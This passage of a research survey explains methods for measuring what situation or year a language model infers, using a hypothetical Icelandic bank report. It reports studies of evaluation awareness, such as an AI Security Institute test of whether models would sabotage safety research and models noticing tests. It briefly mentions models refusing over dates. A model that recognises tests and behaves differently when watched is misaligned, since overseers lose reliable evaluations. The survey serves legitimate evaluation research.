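Mukherjee and colleagues also trained linear probes to read an article's country from the activations. The probes were right 89.5% of the time for a model trained with web addresses and 52.0% for one trained without them. The first model had the address in its prompt, and the probe read the activation at the end of the tag, so the result shows that the model had encoded the country in the address. It does not show that training on addresses helps a model infer the country from the article.

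Training with labels in front may make a model worse at inferring them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used strings from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. Labels in front of half the training strings gave some or all of those choices. The paper then used linear probes to look for the choices in the models' activations on unlabelled strings. After five tokens, probes on models trained with three or five labels were near chance, while probes on a model trained without labels did much better. The gap had mostly closed by 50 to 100 tokens.

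The models' writing also got worse. Given the first five tokens of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did.

A likely reason is that a model has less need to work out the grammar when a label often supplies it. Putting the tag after the text should avoid this, since the model has to predict the tag from what came before. If the tags come first, results from short prompts are the least reliable, and that includes a one-line version of the Icelandic report.

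None of these teams tested whether a predicted tag reveals the situation a model has inferred, and nobody else appears to have done so. Beelen and van Strien come closest, but they compared the predicted year with the true year. A model could date a passage correctly and still continue it as if it came from another decade. A direct test would take prompts of uncertain origin, record the tag the model predicts for each, and check whether that tag matches how the model continues the same prompt without a tag.

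### A model that never trained on tags

Most models weren't specially trained on metadata, but their training text contains a lot of it. News reports open with bylines and datelines, web pages include their own addresses, and library catalogues list books by subject. A researcher can put the Icelandic report in one of these formats and read the model's probabilities for the metadata.

The backward method puts the label before the text. The researcher scores the report after "By our business correspondent, Reykjavik" and again after "Chapter One". The forward method adds a cue that normally follows a text, such as "Filed under:" or the start of a catalogue entry. After "Subjects: Banks and banking – Iceland –", the researcher compares the model's predictions for continuations such as "History" and "Fiction".

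The raw probabilities are misleading because some labels are common everywhere, and long names tend to get low probabilities. The remedy is to subtract each label's log-probability after the same heading with no report before it. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | x) − log p(c) = log p(x | c) − log p(x)

so the subtraction removes the model's prior and leaves the evidence from the text. Suppose that after the report and "Filed under:", the model gives "Business" a probability of 0.12 and "Fiction" 0.003, a ratio of 40 to 1. After "Filed under:" alone, it gives 0.02 and 0.004, or 5 to 1. The report has therefore shifted the odds towards business by a factor of 8. The 40 to 1 is closer to what the model has inferred, and the 8 is what the report contributed.

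Such headings affect some ordinary models much more than others. Gao and colleagues put invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com before test questions. An ordinary model's average score rose from 55.7 to 55.8, and a MeCo model's from 56.7 to 57.2. Putting Wikipedia's address first, however, made both models write less toxic text. Mukherjee and colleagues gave their place tags to 20 off-the-shelf models, which switched answers on 2.3% to 25.3% of the pairs. Size did not predict how often a model switched. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model switched on 3.6% of the pairs and the 2-billion-parameter one on 22.4%.

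A label may therefore have no effect because the model ignores the heading, rather than because it has inferred nothing about the source. Testing on texts of known origin will show which explanation is right.

### Where the readings go wrong

A heading that the researcher adds gives the model evidence about the document. Catalogue entries describe books, so adding one after the Icelandic report makes a novel more likely before the model has predicted a subject. Subtracting the baseline removes the heading's general tendency to make books more likely, but not its effect on how the model interprets this report. Using several headings that favour different kinds of document, such as a catalogue entry and "Filed under:", is a better safeguard than using one. Training the model on text with tags inserted at random points would largely remove the problem, which is the best argument for the extra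 work.

Mislabelled training pages limit how strong a tag can be as evidence. If one fiction page in 100 carries a news site's address, a model that has learned this should treat such an address as at most about 100 to 1 evidence against fiction. Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit to keeping training tags genuine and make this obvious to the model. They think false tags are acceptable in later prompts, as long as none appear in training.

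Even a correct label may not identify what the researcher wants to measure. Newspaper sites also publish short stories and satirical columns, and a wire report copied to a forum gets the forum's address. Some of Fan and colleagues' topic and format labels came from classifiers and others from a language model. A model trained on those labels learns to predict what the labeller would assign, including its mistakes.

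Chat training can reduce a model's response to tags. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models further on instructions, keeping the tags in place. In the same set of tests, the share of pairs on which the model switched fell from 25% to about 14% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 8.2% to 6.5% for the 1-billion-parameter one. These tests used tags the model reads, and the effect of chat training on the tags a model predicts remains untested.

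A chat prompt containing a pasted news report also has two sources, the newspaper that published the report and the user who pasted it in, and a tag opened at the end of the prompt could refer to either. Where the base model is available, running it and the chat model on the report alone will show how much chat training affects the prediction.

The source a model predicts also doesn't show whether the model treats the text as true. Keskar and colleagues warn against using their attributions to measure truth. They note that CTRL often assigned contradictory statements to the same sources, because competing claims tend to appear in the same places. A novel set in October 2008, when Iceland's three largest banks failed, can also be accurate about the banks. A model could give a passage from it an 88% chance of being fiction and still treat the failures as real.

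## Working out which year the model assumes

The date a model predicts for a document can differ from the year it treats as the present. A chat model may date a pasted newspaper to 1860 and still write about 1900 in the past tense. The assumed present is useful for comparing methods because it is a single number that researchers can check. It should fall near the model's *cutoff*, the date its training data ends, unless the prompt gives a later date, and developers usually publish the cutoff. The main comparison comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which measures both the *associative* current year, inferred from verb tense, and the *declarative* current year, obtained by asking the model.

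### The year in the verbs

The indirect method needs only a model's next-word probabilities:

1. Give the model "In 1950 there" and record the probability of each next word.
2. Add up the probabilities of "was" and "were". Separately, add up those of "is", "are" and "will".
3. Repeat for every year up to 2050.
4. Take the first year in which the past-tense total is the smaller one.

The probabilities of present and future verbs are added together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average in every base model tested, so other continuations hardly matter.

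These invented figures show how the last step works.

| Prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 88% | 6% |
| In 2022 there | 71% | 22% |
| In 2023 there | 44% | 49% |
| In 2024 there | 17% | 77% |

The indirect year is 2023. It would be 2024 if four percentage points in the 2023 row moved from the right-hand column to the left, so anyone using the method should look at the whole curve as well as the crossing point.

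Across 13 base models, the indirect year differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was too early in eight and too late in one. An older method, which looks for the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error to 0.75 years, but gave January 2029 for OLMo2-7B, five years too late.

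The shift from past to future also appeared with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in 2019, there magically". The method depends on the speaker's viewpoint staying in the present. For example, "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there" should continue with "were" whatever the current year is.

### Asking for the year

For the direct method, van Adrichem and colleagues wrote ten prompts in two forms. They gave base models text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and chat models instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?" The direct year is the average of the model's most probable answers, rounded to a whole year.

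They tracked the assumed year through the training of OLMo2, a family of open models whose data and intermediate versions are public. At the end of pre-training, the 1-billion-parameter model gave a direct year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, although its cutoff was December 2023. After fine-tuning on example conversations, all ten prompts produced 2023, and the model's average probability for its answer rose from about 6% to 60%. The indirect year was already 2023 before fine-tuning.

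Some of the scatter in the base models' answers comes from the prompts. One prompt reads "Write a story. Story: The year is", and 1887 is a perfectly reasonable continuation for a base model to give. The researchers also kept only wordings that both the base and the fine-tuned models would answer with a year, so the ten prompts are a selected set.

Two changes to the fine-tuning data help explain why the answers settled. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the answers to different prompts still agreed, but on 2021. When they shifted the years in the data by a fixed amount, the direct year moved by the same amount, to within a year. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

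Fine-tuning also affects whether a model accepts a date it reads. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) uses 800 prompts that ask Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026, and counts how often its reasoning or answer expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts. The doubts persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example responses, but not when other companies' models had written them. Swapping the responses on only the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date removed the doubts. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, so the model must also have learned to express these doubts from examples that never mention a date.

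### When the system prompt names a year

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then ran 351 tests, replacing 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The direct year matched the stated year in 94.6% of tests and missed by 0.45 years on average. The indirect year matched in 1.7%. For a version fine-tuned without the system prompt, the direct year matched in 50.7% of tests and the indirect year in 1.4%.

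The 1.7% is six years out of 351. In every test, the indirect year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the stated years. Results for other models were less clear. The table shows seven of the ten models the researchers tested that had no special training on dated system prompts.

| Model | Direct year matches | Indirect year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
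| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, the stated year changed the verbs more often than it changed the answer. In Qwen3.5 27B, it changed the verbs in over half of the tests. The two measures often disagree across the table, but only some models have an indirect year that almost never changes. The scoring also requires an exact match, so a model whose indirect year was always one year off would score zero.

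Most of the 351 stated years are also implausible. Nobody was running a chat model in 1900, so a system prompt that gives that date probably comes from a test or a game. A model that follows Bayes' rule could answer "1900", as instructed, and still write about 1950 in the past tense. The informative tests are the few years in which someone might really use the model. For both OLMo2-1B versions, the indirect year was 2029 when the prompt stated 2029, but 2020 when it stated 2017. The researchers did not report a separate score for plausible years, which would be more informative than the overall percentage.

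### Changing the model from inside

If both measures depend on one stored value, changing that value should change both. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for such a value in the activations of OLMo2-7B using distributed alignment search. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". At one layer and one word, they trained a single direction so that replacing the 1960 run's position along it with the 2040 run's would change the model's verb from past to future tense.

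The search found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the expected verb in only 14% of swaps, the share of pairs where both prompts already called for the same tense. In a model with random weights, the search failed completely.

To check what the direction encodes, the researchers also copied the activation for a number in a sum, such as 1789 in "732 - 1 + 1789 is", into a prompt about a year. In layers 1 to 6, this set the tense in at least 97% of cases, although the number was not a date. By layer 24, it did so in 15%. The model therefore seems to encode the size of a four-digit number in its early layers and link it to dates later.

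The search included variables for the year in the prompt and the tense of the verb, but none for the present year. The result shows how the model gets from "1960" to "was", but it does not locate a stored present year that the model compares with 1960. The model might not store one, and might instead have learned a tense for each year separately.

For the direct year, the researchers used a cruder intervention. They set the output of one component to zero across five consecutive layers at a single word, and measured how much the probability of the predicted year's first three digits changed. On the indirect task, the same intervention had its largest effects at the year in early layers and at the final word in later ones. With "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and two similar prompts, the places with the largest effects changed with the wording. The first word often had the largest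 effect even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to direct spare attention there. This suggests that the model has no fixed route to the direct answer. The evidence is weaker than for the indirect answer, because the researchers did not run the alignment search on the direct task.

Editing the model's weights, its learned numbers, separates the two measures most clearly. The researchers used ROME, a method that changes a single fact, on the statement of the current year. They used MEMIT, which changes many associations at once, on the links between years and tenses. They tried each method with eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

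- After the ROME edits, the direct year matched all eight targets, while the indirect year stayed between 2020 and 2023.
- After the MEMIT edits, the indirect year came within six years of every target and matched five exactly, while the direct year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

Each measure can therefore change without the other. But these methods are designed to make narrow changes, which can alter one use of a piece of knowledge and leave other uses alone. The edits were also made only on the 1-billion-parameter model, because editing the larger ones would have taken too much compute.

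Fine-tuning on shifted years gave results between those two. The indirect year moved toward future targets, reaching 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for 2058, but stayed at 2020 for targets of 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017. This is probably because the pre-training data contains many sentences like "In 1995 there was" and few about 2045, so fine-tuning has less to override when the target year is in the future.

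### A belief about the present or a habit of grammar

Counting words in the training data reproduces much of the indirect result. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples from OLMo2's two pre-training stages. The crossing point in the counts moved from 2020 in the first stage to 2024 in the second. In the models, it moved from 2021 to 2023 (1B) and from 2022 to 2024 (7B). A model could therefore pass the indirect test by learning which verbs go with which numbers, without inferring what year it is.

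One way to check this is to name an event without giving its date. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the OLMo2 models 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The models mostly used the past tense throughout, even for events after the cutoff. This suggests that the tense depends more on a written year than on any sense of what has already happened. The evidence is weak, because "During the" usually opens an account of the past, and a small model may not know when the event takes place.

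The evidence is not enough to support the opposite reading, that the verbs reveal the model's real belief and the direct answer is only obedience. The direct answer is what matters to a user who asks which year it is or a program that calculates someone's age, because both depend on the stated year. For someone checking whether a model can write as if it were 1988, the verbs matter more, and a model that answers "What year is it?" correctly may still get them wrong.

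A date before a text can change a model's word choice if the model has learned in training to use such dates, as Beelen and van Strien's newspaper model did. OLMo2's pre-training did not systematically date texts this way, which may be why stating a year had so little effect on its verbs.

### Other ways to read the year

No published reply to van Adrichem and colleagues appears to exist yet, but several related tests also estimate the year a model assumes. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 chat models to rate how similar pairs of years are, for all years from 1525 to 2524. People distinguish nearby things more finely than distant ones, so they looked for the period in which each model rated neighbouring years least alike. The result was fairly clear for only five models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. The verb method put the smaller Llama-3.1-8B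 at 2022. Li, Yao and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers affect their estimates, and they used 2025 for every model in the rest of their analysis.

Asking a model for its cutoff is different from asking it for the present year, and it can get either one badly wrong. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the date at which their scores dropped. gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but its scores dropped in September 2023. Grok-4 gave November 2023, but its scores held up until late 2024. A model can also be right about its cutoff and wrong about the present year, because people use models long after training ends.

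A test could state a year and check whether it changes the facts a model recalls, for example by saying that the year is 2011 and asking who the US president is. This would avoid relying on verb tense or asking the model directly. But a wrong answer would be hard to interpret, because models attach facts to dates unreliably. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability of an answer such as "Barack Obama" after a question about a correct year and after the same question about a wrong one. The five best models favoured the correct date in 72 to 83% of comparisons, but in the preprint the most robust model handled only 6% of facts without a mistake.

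A change in a model's output when the date in its prompt changes does not by itself show that the model has taken in the date. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompts of six chat models. When they replaced one date from 2024 to 2026 with another, the answers to a median of 6.6% of test questions switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once (4.2%). Much of the effect is therefore general sensitivity to small changes. At some extreme dates, Llama models reacted to the date itself. One refused to answer because its knowledge ended in December 2023 and the stated year was 3846.

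A model's written reasoning can also conflict with its answer. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post with examples from February 2026, describes Gemini 3 Pro correctly naming the head of the US Department of War after reasoning that the 2026 search results were probably satire or from an alternate reality. In another example, the model took the date in its prompt as a further sign that someone was testing it. The direct method would have recorded an ordinary answer in both cases.

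To find the year a model assumes while reading a document, a researcher could put the Icelandic report before "In 2009 there" and the same phrase with other years, then find the year where the predicted verb switches from past to future tense. Repeating this with the report's dateline changed from 2008 to 2019 would show whether the dateline affects the switch. Testing the phrases without the report gives a baseline. If the switch stays at the baseline year under both datelines, either the model isn't using the date or its learned association between years and tenses is too strong for one document to shift. Adding a mention of "next year's budget" to the report and checking which year the model gives in its continuation would help separate those explanations.

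## Sampling descriptions and asking questions

Using a model's verbs to infer which year it assumes requires the probabilities of its next words, but companies that sell access to chat models often return only text. A researcher who has only text can still have the model write more of the document, stop it and ask a question, read its reasoning for remarks about the setting, or dispute what it has said.

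### Having the model write the editor's note

The model could continue the Icelandic report for several paragraphs without showing whether it treats the report as news or as part of a novel. A useful cue makes the model write something that depends on the difference. After "Editor's note:", it might correct a figure in a news report, or mention that the story first appeared in an anthology. After "About the author:", it might describe a financial correspondent or a novelist. Having the model write the next day's headline or a reader's letter shows whether the closure is still in the news or whether readers believed the report.

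Chat models need a different cue because they reply to a message instead of continuing a page. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) has the model write the user's next message. "Thanks, I'll bring euros" implies a traveller, and "Correct, next item" implies a test. Garbled text may only mean that the model never learned to write users' messages in training.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the same cue after the report every time and start each sample afresh at a temperature of 1. Temperature sets how random the choice of words is. At 1, words come up as often as the model's probabilities imply. At 0, the model always takes the likeliest word, so 50 samples would be 50 near-identical copies.
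2. Decide how many samples to take before looking at any. Stopping once the result looks clear exaggerates it.
3. Write the coding scheme in advance. For example, a note that names a novel or an anthology counts as fiction, a corrected figure counts as real news, and a note that would suit either counts as "can't tell".
4. Have two people code every sample separately, and report how often they agree.
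5. Report the share in each category with an interval.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of how fake news affects AI forecasters, Zhang and Stadie (2026) also fixed every measure and rule before the run that used it. When a finding depended on a threshold, they checked that it still held at half and double that threshold.

Suppose the researcher takes 50 editor's notes and codes 38 as fiction, which is 76%. A standard 95% interval for a share p out of n samples (the Wilson interval) is

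[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.76 and n = 50, this gives an interval of 63% to 86%, centered on 74%. With 200 samples and the same p, the interval would be about 70% to 81%.

If the second coder marks 37 notes as fiction and the two agree on 45 of the 50, they agree 90% of the time. But two people who each call about three-quarters of the notes fiction would agree on about 62% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A low kappa usually means the scheme is vague, and the researcher should rewrite it and code a new batch.

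The interval accounts only for random variation between samples, not for the choice of cue. A different cue, such as "About the author:", could easily give a share outside it. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a benchmark of how far assertive wording pushes models towards a particular answer, compared three phrasings of its prompts. The shift was 42.5 percentage points with one phrasing, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with the third. When the analysis treated phrasing as a source of uncertainty, the interval widened considerably, to 20.7–42.0 points. A researcher with a budget of 200 samples will probably learn more from four cues with 50 samples each than from one cue with 200.

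### What the 76% measures

The 76% estimates how often the model's samples call the report fiction. It doesn't show that the model believed the report was fiction in 38 runs and something else in the other 12. All 50 runs had the same text, and so the same internal state, until the model sampled its first word.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model is asked to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The experimenter keeps the temperature at 0 until the user asks for the number, then raises it for the answer. The answer can differ from run to run even though every run was identical up to that point, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each run.

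The 76% may also differ from the probability of fiction the model would act on without the cue. Like a catalogue heading, the cue itself makes fiction more likely, because editor's notes are more common in anthologies than in wire reports. Putting the same cue after real reports and published stories shows how large this effect is. If a fifth of the notes after real wire reports label them as fiction, the Icelandic result should be compared with a baseline of one fifth.

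Continuations also show what is typical of a kind of document, which can hide what the model would say about the facts. In a demonstration by Hubinger and colleagues, text-davinci-003 denied that a full solution to AI alignment existed, as a real article with that title probably would. They also found that GPT-3.5, when told to write from a later date, tended to use "today" for the actual present, as a person writing about the future now might. Likewise, a novelist who includes a newspaper page in a novel will write it in newspaper style, with a sober editor's note underneath. The coding scheme puts such a note under "can't tell" because it would fit either a real newspaper or a novel. If a large share of continuations are coded this way, the cue isn't distinguishing between the situations.

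Their examples were also single samples at temperature 0. An earlier version of the paper included an example with a future date in the heading, but they removed it after further tests left them unsure whether the effect was real.

### Interrupting with a question

Asking the model is quicker than sampling descriptions. An open question, such as "What kind of document is this, and who wrote it?", allows answers the researcher didn't anticipate, but the replies then have to be coded in the same way as sampled descriptions. A question with fixed options gives a number directly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, ask the model to complete "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compare its probabilities for "real" and "fictional", averaged over three wordings and three system prompts. Their score is the average probability of "real" for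 24 real names minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. For the Icelandic example, the prompt would be "Are the events in this report real or fictional? They are". Where the probabilities aren't available, the researcher can count the answers over many samples.

Asking a model about its situation can change its answer. People seldom ask whether an ordinary news report is fiction, so a model that follows Bayes' rule should assign fiction a higher probability after reading that question. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the error of treating a later answer as proof that the model had already settled on it. Investigators who questioned Claude after its security incidents in 2026 faced the same difficulty.

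For this reason, a researcher should ask the question in a copy of the conversation and let the original run on without it. The question still affects the answer in the copy. Li and colleagues use AUROC to limit this effect, since a question that raises every transcript's score equally leaves the AUROC unchanged. But if the question raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests, the AUROC changes, and they know of no way to measure this uneven effect by asking the model.

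The wording of a question can reverse the model's answer. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 different questions about the same transcripts, which came from a coding benchmark and a benchmark of professional work. The score for "test" was between 0.00 and 0.05 when they asked about the motivation behind the exchange, and above 0.89 when they asked about its origin. Both answers may be reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks.

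Li and colleagues dropped one question from an older set because it falsely assumed that real use always involves a human user, and so would have mislabelled automatic traffic such as an email-sorting program. Using the older fixed set for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model.

Adding "verify independently" to a question can also change a model's answers. In *AfriSyCo*, the instruction made models choose the target answer less often overall, but it nearly doubled the increase caused by assertive wording, from 20.5 to 40.2 points.

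A chat model also answers as an assistant discussing a document rather than as a voice within it, and its trained habits can determine the reply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary Llama model about events after its training ended. It declined to answer about half the time, saying that the events were too recent. Such a refusal gives little evidence about whether the model takes a passage to be news.

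A model's self-reports are a poor guide to its knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' accuracy on dated facts with their self-reported knowledge of each period. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it reported knowledge of periods up to early 2023. Frontier models underreported their knowledge.

### Judging whether a newspaper excerpt is authentic

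In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues made an early attempt to identify a model's inferred situation by asking it questions. They gave text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles, changed the dates, and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022, including ones it had accepted under earlier dates and ones whose content gave no hint of a year. It was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100.

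GPT-3.5 also missed obvious clues. It accepted a report of snow in New York dated July, and a report of Democratic gains in the midterms dated to odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms. Hubinger and colleagues took the results as weak evidence that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They called the evidence preliminary and gave no counts, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

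Zhang and Stadie ran a much larger test of the same kind on four 2026 models. They showed the models 975 passages, one at a time with the date, and asked whether each was fabricated. Some passages came from genuine recent news, and the rest came from fake news-wire reports of invented events, written by an AI model outside the test.

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Ratio |
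|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for a verdict of "fabricated", which is only about 2 for the four models combined. If one passage in five is invented, a passage judged fabricated has about a 35% chance of being invented. A verdict of "genuine" is much stronger evidence, because the models gave it to 54% of the genuine passages and 2% of the invented ones.

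Like text-davinci-002, these models still have trouble with events after their training ended, because real and invented news are equally unfamiliar to them. The same doubt would apply to the Icelandic report if it were dated after the model's cutoff, and a verdict of "fabricated" might mean only that the closure was missing from the training data.

When the models were told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. This shows that they could tell the passages apart, though their answers to the yes-or-no question had mostly not revealed it. But they may have relied on writing style rather than the events described, since an AI had written every fake article and current models are good at recognising AI writing.

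*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured that skill on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2% of the articles that the dedicated AI-text detector Pangram labelled as AI-written, and 1.8% of those it labelled as human. Pangram's labels can be wrong, so these figures measure agreement between two detectors. In a separate check on 190 dated documents, replacing every year with 2026 didn't change the models' verdicts.

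That is a clear contrast with 2023, when changing the date could flip the answer. The comparison isn't exact, because asking who wrote a text is different from asking whether it is authentic, and 2026 was the current year, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used years far in the future. A closer repeat would redate the same articles to 2050 and 2100 and ask today's models whether the articles are authentic.

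### Remarks that nobody asked for

Many chat models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unprompted remarks there, such as "this looks like a comprehension exercise", are evidence of which situation the model has inferred. The UK AI Security Institute measured both unprompted remarks and answers to questions in the same models when it tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research.

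Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, define *unprompted evaluation awareness* as mentions of being tested in a model's reasoning or output. *Prompted evaluation awareness* is its ability to tell tests from real use when someone asks. For the unprompted measure, a language model scanned the transcripts for such mentions and people reviewed the ones it flagged. For the prompted measure, they used two methods:

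- In a pairwise comparison, the model reads two transcripts in random order and picks the one more likely to come from a test.
- In post-hoc questioning, the model gets a single transcript as its own conversation so far, followed by a question about whether it was a test.

The real-use transcripts came from the institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The two measures ranked the models differently. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. But when asked, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use, by two to three percentage points in some settings. Counting remarks alone would have suggested that Opus was much less able than Sonnet to recognise a test.

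Prompted recognition depended heavily on the task. When the simulated sessions covered the same everyday work as the real ones, most models did worse than chance in pairwise comparisons, and the best reached 62%. They were much better at picking out the sabotage scenarios, and in their explanations they often cited the high stakes, which the institute's ordinary coding work lacked. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by the task itself from awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, such as a clumsy simulated user. Improving the simulation removes only the second kind.

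The results also depend on how the researcher counts remarks. In this set-up, a second AI plays the user and can rewind the conversation if the model under test grows suspicious. Counting only the final version of each conversation would leave out many suspicious remarks, so Souly and colleagues separately report results for the final version, any version and the average over all versions. Their scanner also counted hypothetical remarks, and models often raised the possibility of a test but then reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Reviewing only flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not remarks the scanner missed, so a random sample of unflagged transcripts is worth reading too.

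If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it is unaware of the test. GPT-5 made no such remarks, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, and it writes little other text when it uses tools. *Propensity Inference* (2026) therefore limits its analysis to models whose reasoning was consistently visible. Li and colleagues treat the rate at which models mention tests as a lower bound on their awareness. They cite earlier work in which models without a chain of thought mentioned tests less than 1% of the time but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them.

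Zhang and Stadie's forecasting results show that models' answers to a direct question can differ greatly from the reasons they write while doing a task. Asked directly, the models flagged 98% of the invented articles. When they used the same articles to make forecasts, their written reasons questioned the invented event only 4% to 6% of the time. The direct question exaggerated their doubts, since they also flagged a lot of genuine news. But they picked the fake 94% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely their reasons questioned the event. The forecasting prompt asked the models to weigh the evidence, and they did so but did not check it.

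A model's remark that it is being tested may also have no effect on what it does. Heidari and colleagues review conflicting results. In one set of experiments, stating awareness of a test had little effect on how open models behaved on benchmarks, while in another it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In a further study, models trained on documents about how tests are designed scored as safer without mentioning tests.

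### Disputing the answer

A model can repeat a claim from its prompt without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues designed tests of *belief depth*, which is how far a model treats a claim like its ordinary knowledge. They compared three ways of putting 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time: stating the claim in a system prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training on synthetic documents written as if the claim were true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

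Some tests ask questions that depend on the claim without mentioning it. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For the Icelandic report, the equivalents could be:

- "Write a packing list for a weekend in Reykjavik."
- "How are Icelandic supermarkets paying their suppliers this week?"
- "Estimate how much cash an Icelandic household needs for a month."

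A model should put cash on the packing list if it treats the closure as real, and answer as if the banks were open if it treats the report as fiction.

The researchers also tested the models under pressure. They told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, or had a second AI argue against the claim over four turns. The models with the claim in their system prompt did well on the dependent questions but often abandoned the claim under pressure. The models trained on documents mostly kept it, except when the claim was among the most absurd. Answers to dependent questions therefore show that a model is using a claim, but it may be doing so only because the claim is in its prompt.

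The same model can give conflicting results. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also discarded answers that their AI judge found ambiguous. Studies that use this method should report how many answers they discard, since a model that hedges may give many ambiguous ones.

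Sutradhar and Roger added a stricter criterion, counting a response as belief in a prompt's claim only if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, in either the answer or the reasoning. "The banks are shut" could meet this criterion, but "According to the report, the banks are shut" would not. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, met it on 9% of simple questions. When the model went along with a claim, it almost always mentioned where the claim came from. A careful reader who knew about an event only from a report would also cite the report, so the criterion suits claims about familiar subjects better than recent news.

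In their pressure test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses one fixed line, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adds tests in which the model criticises its own answer. Each of these tests can measure deference instead of belief. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark built on the "Are you sure?" question, starts from the observation that models sometimes give up correct answers to please the user.

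Matched challenges to both answers help to separate deference to the user from the model's own leaning. If the model answers that the Icelandic report is fiction, the researcher replies that the central bank has confirmed the closure. In another copy of the conversation, the researcher sets the model's answer to "real" and replies that the report comes from a novel. A model that gives way equally often in both cases is probably deferring to the user, while one that gives up only "real" was leaning towards fiction. The difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

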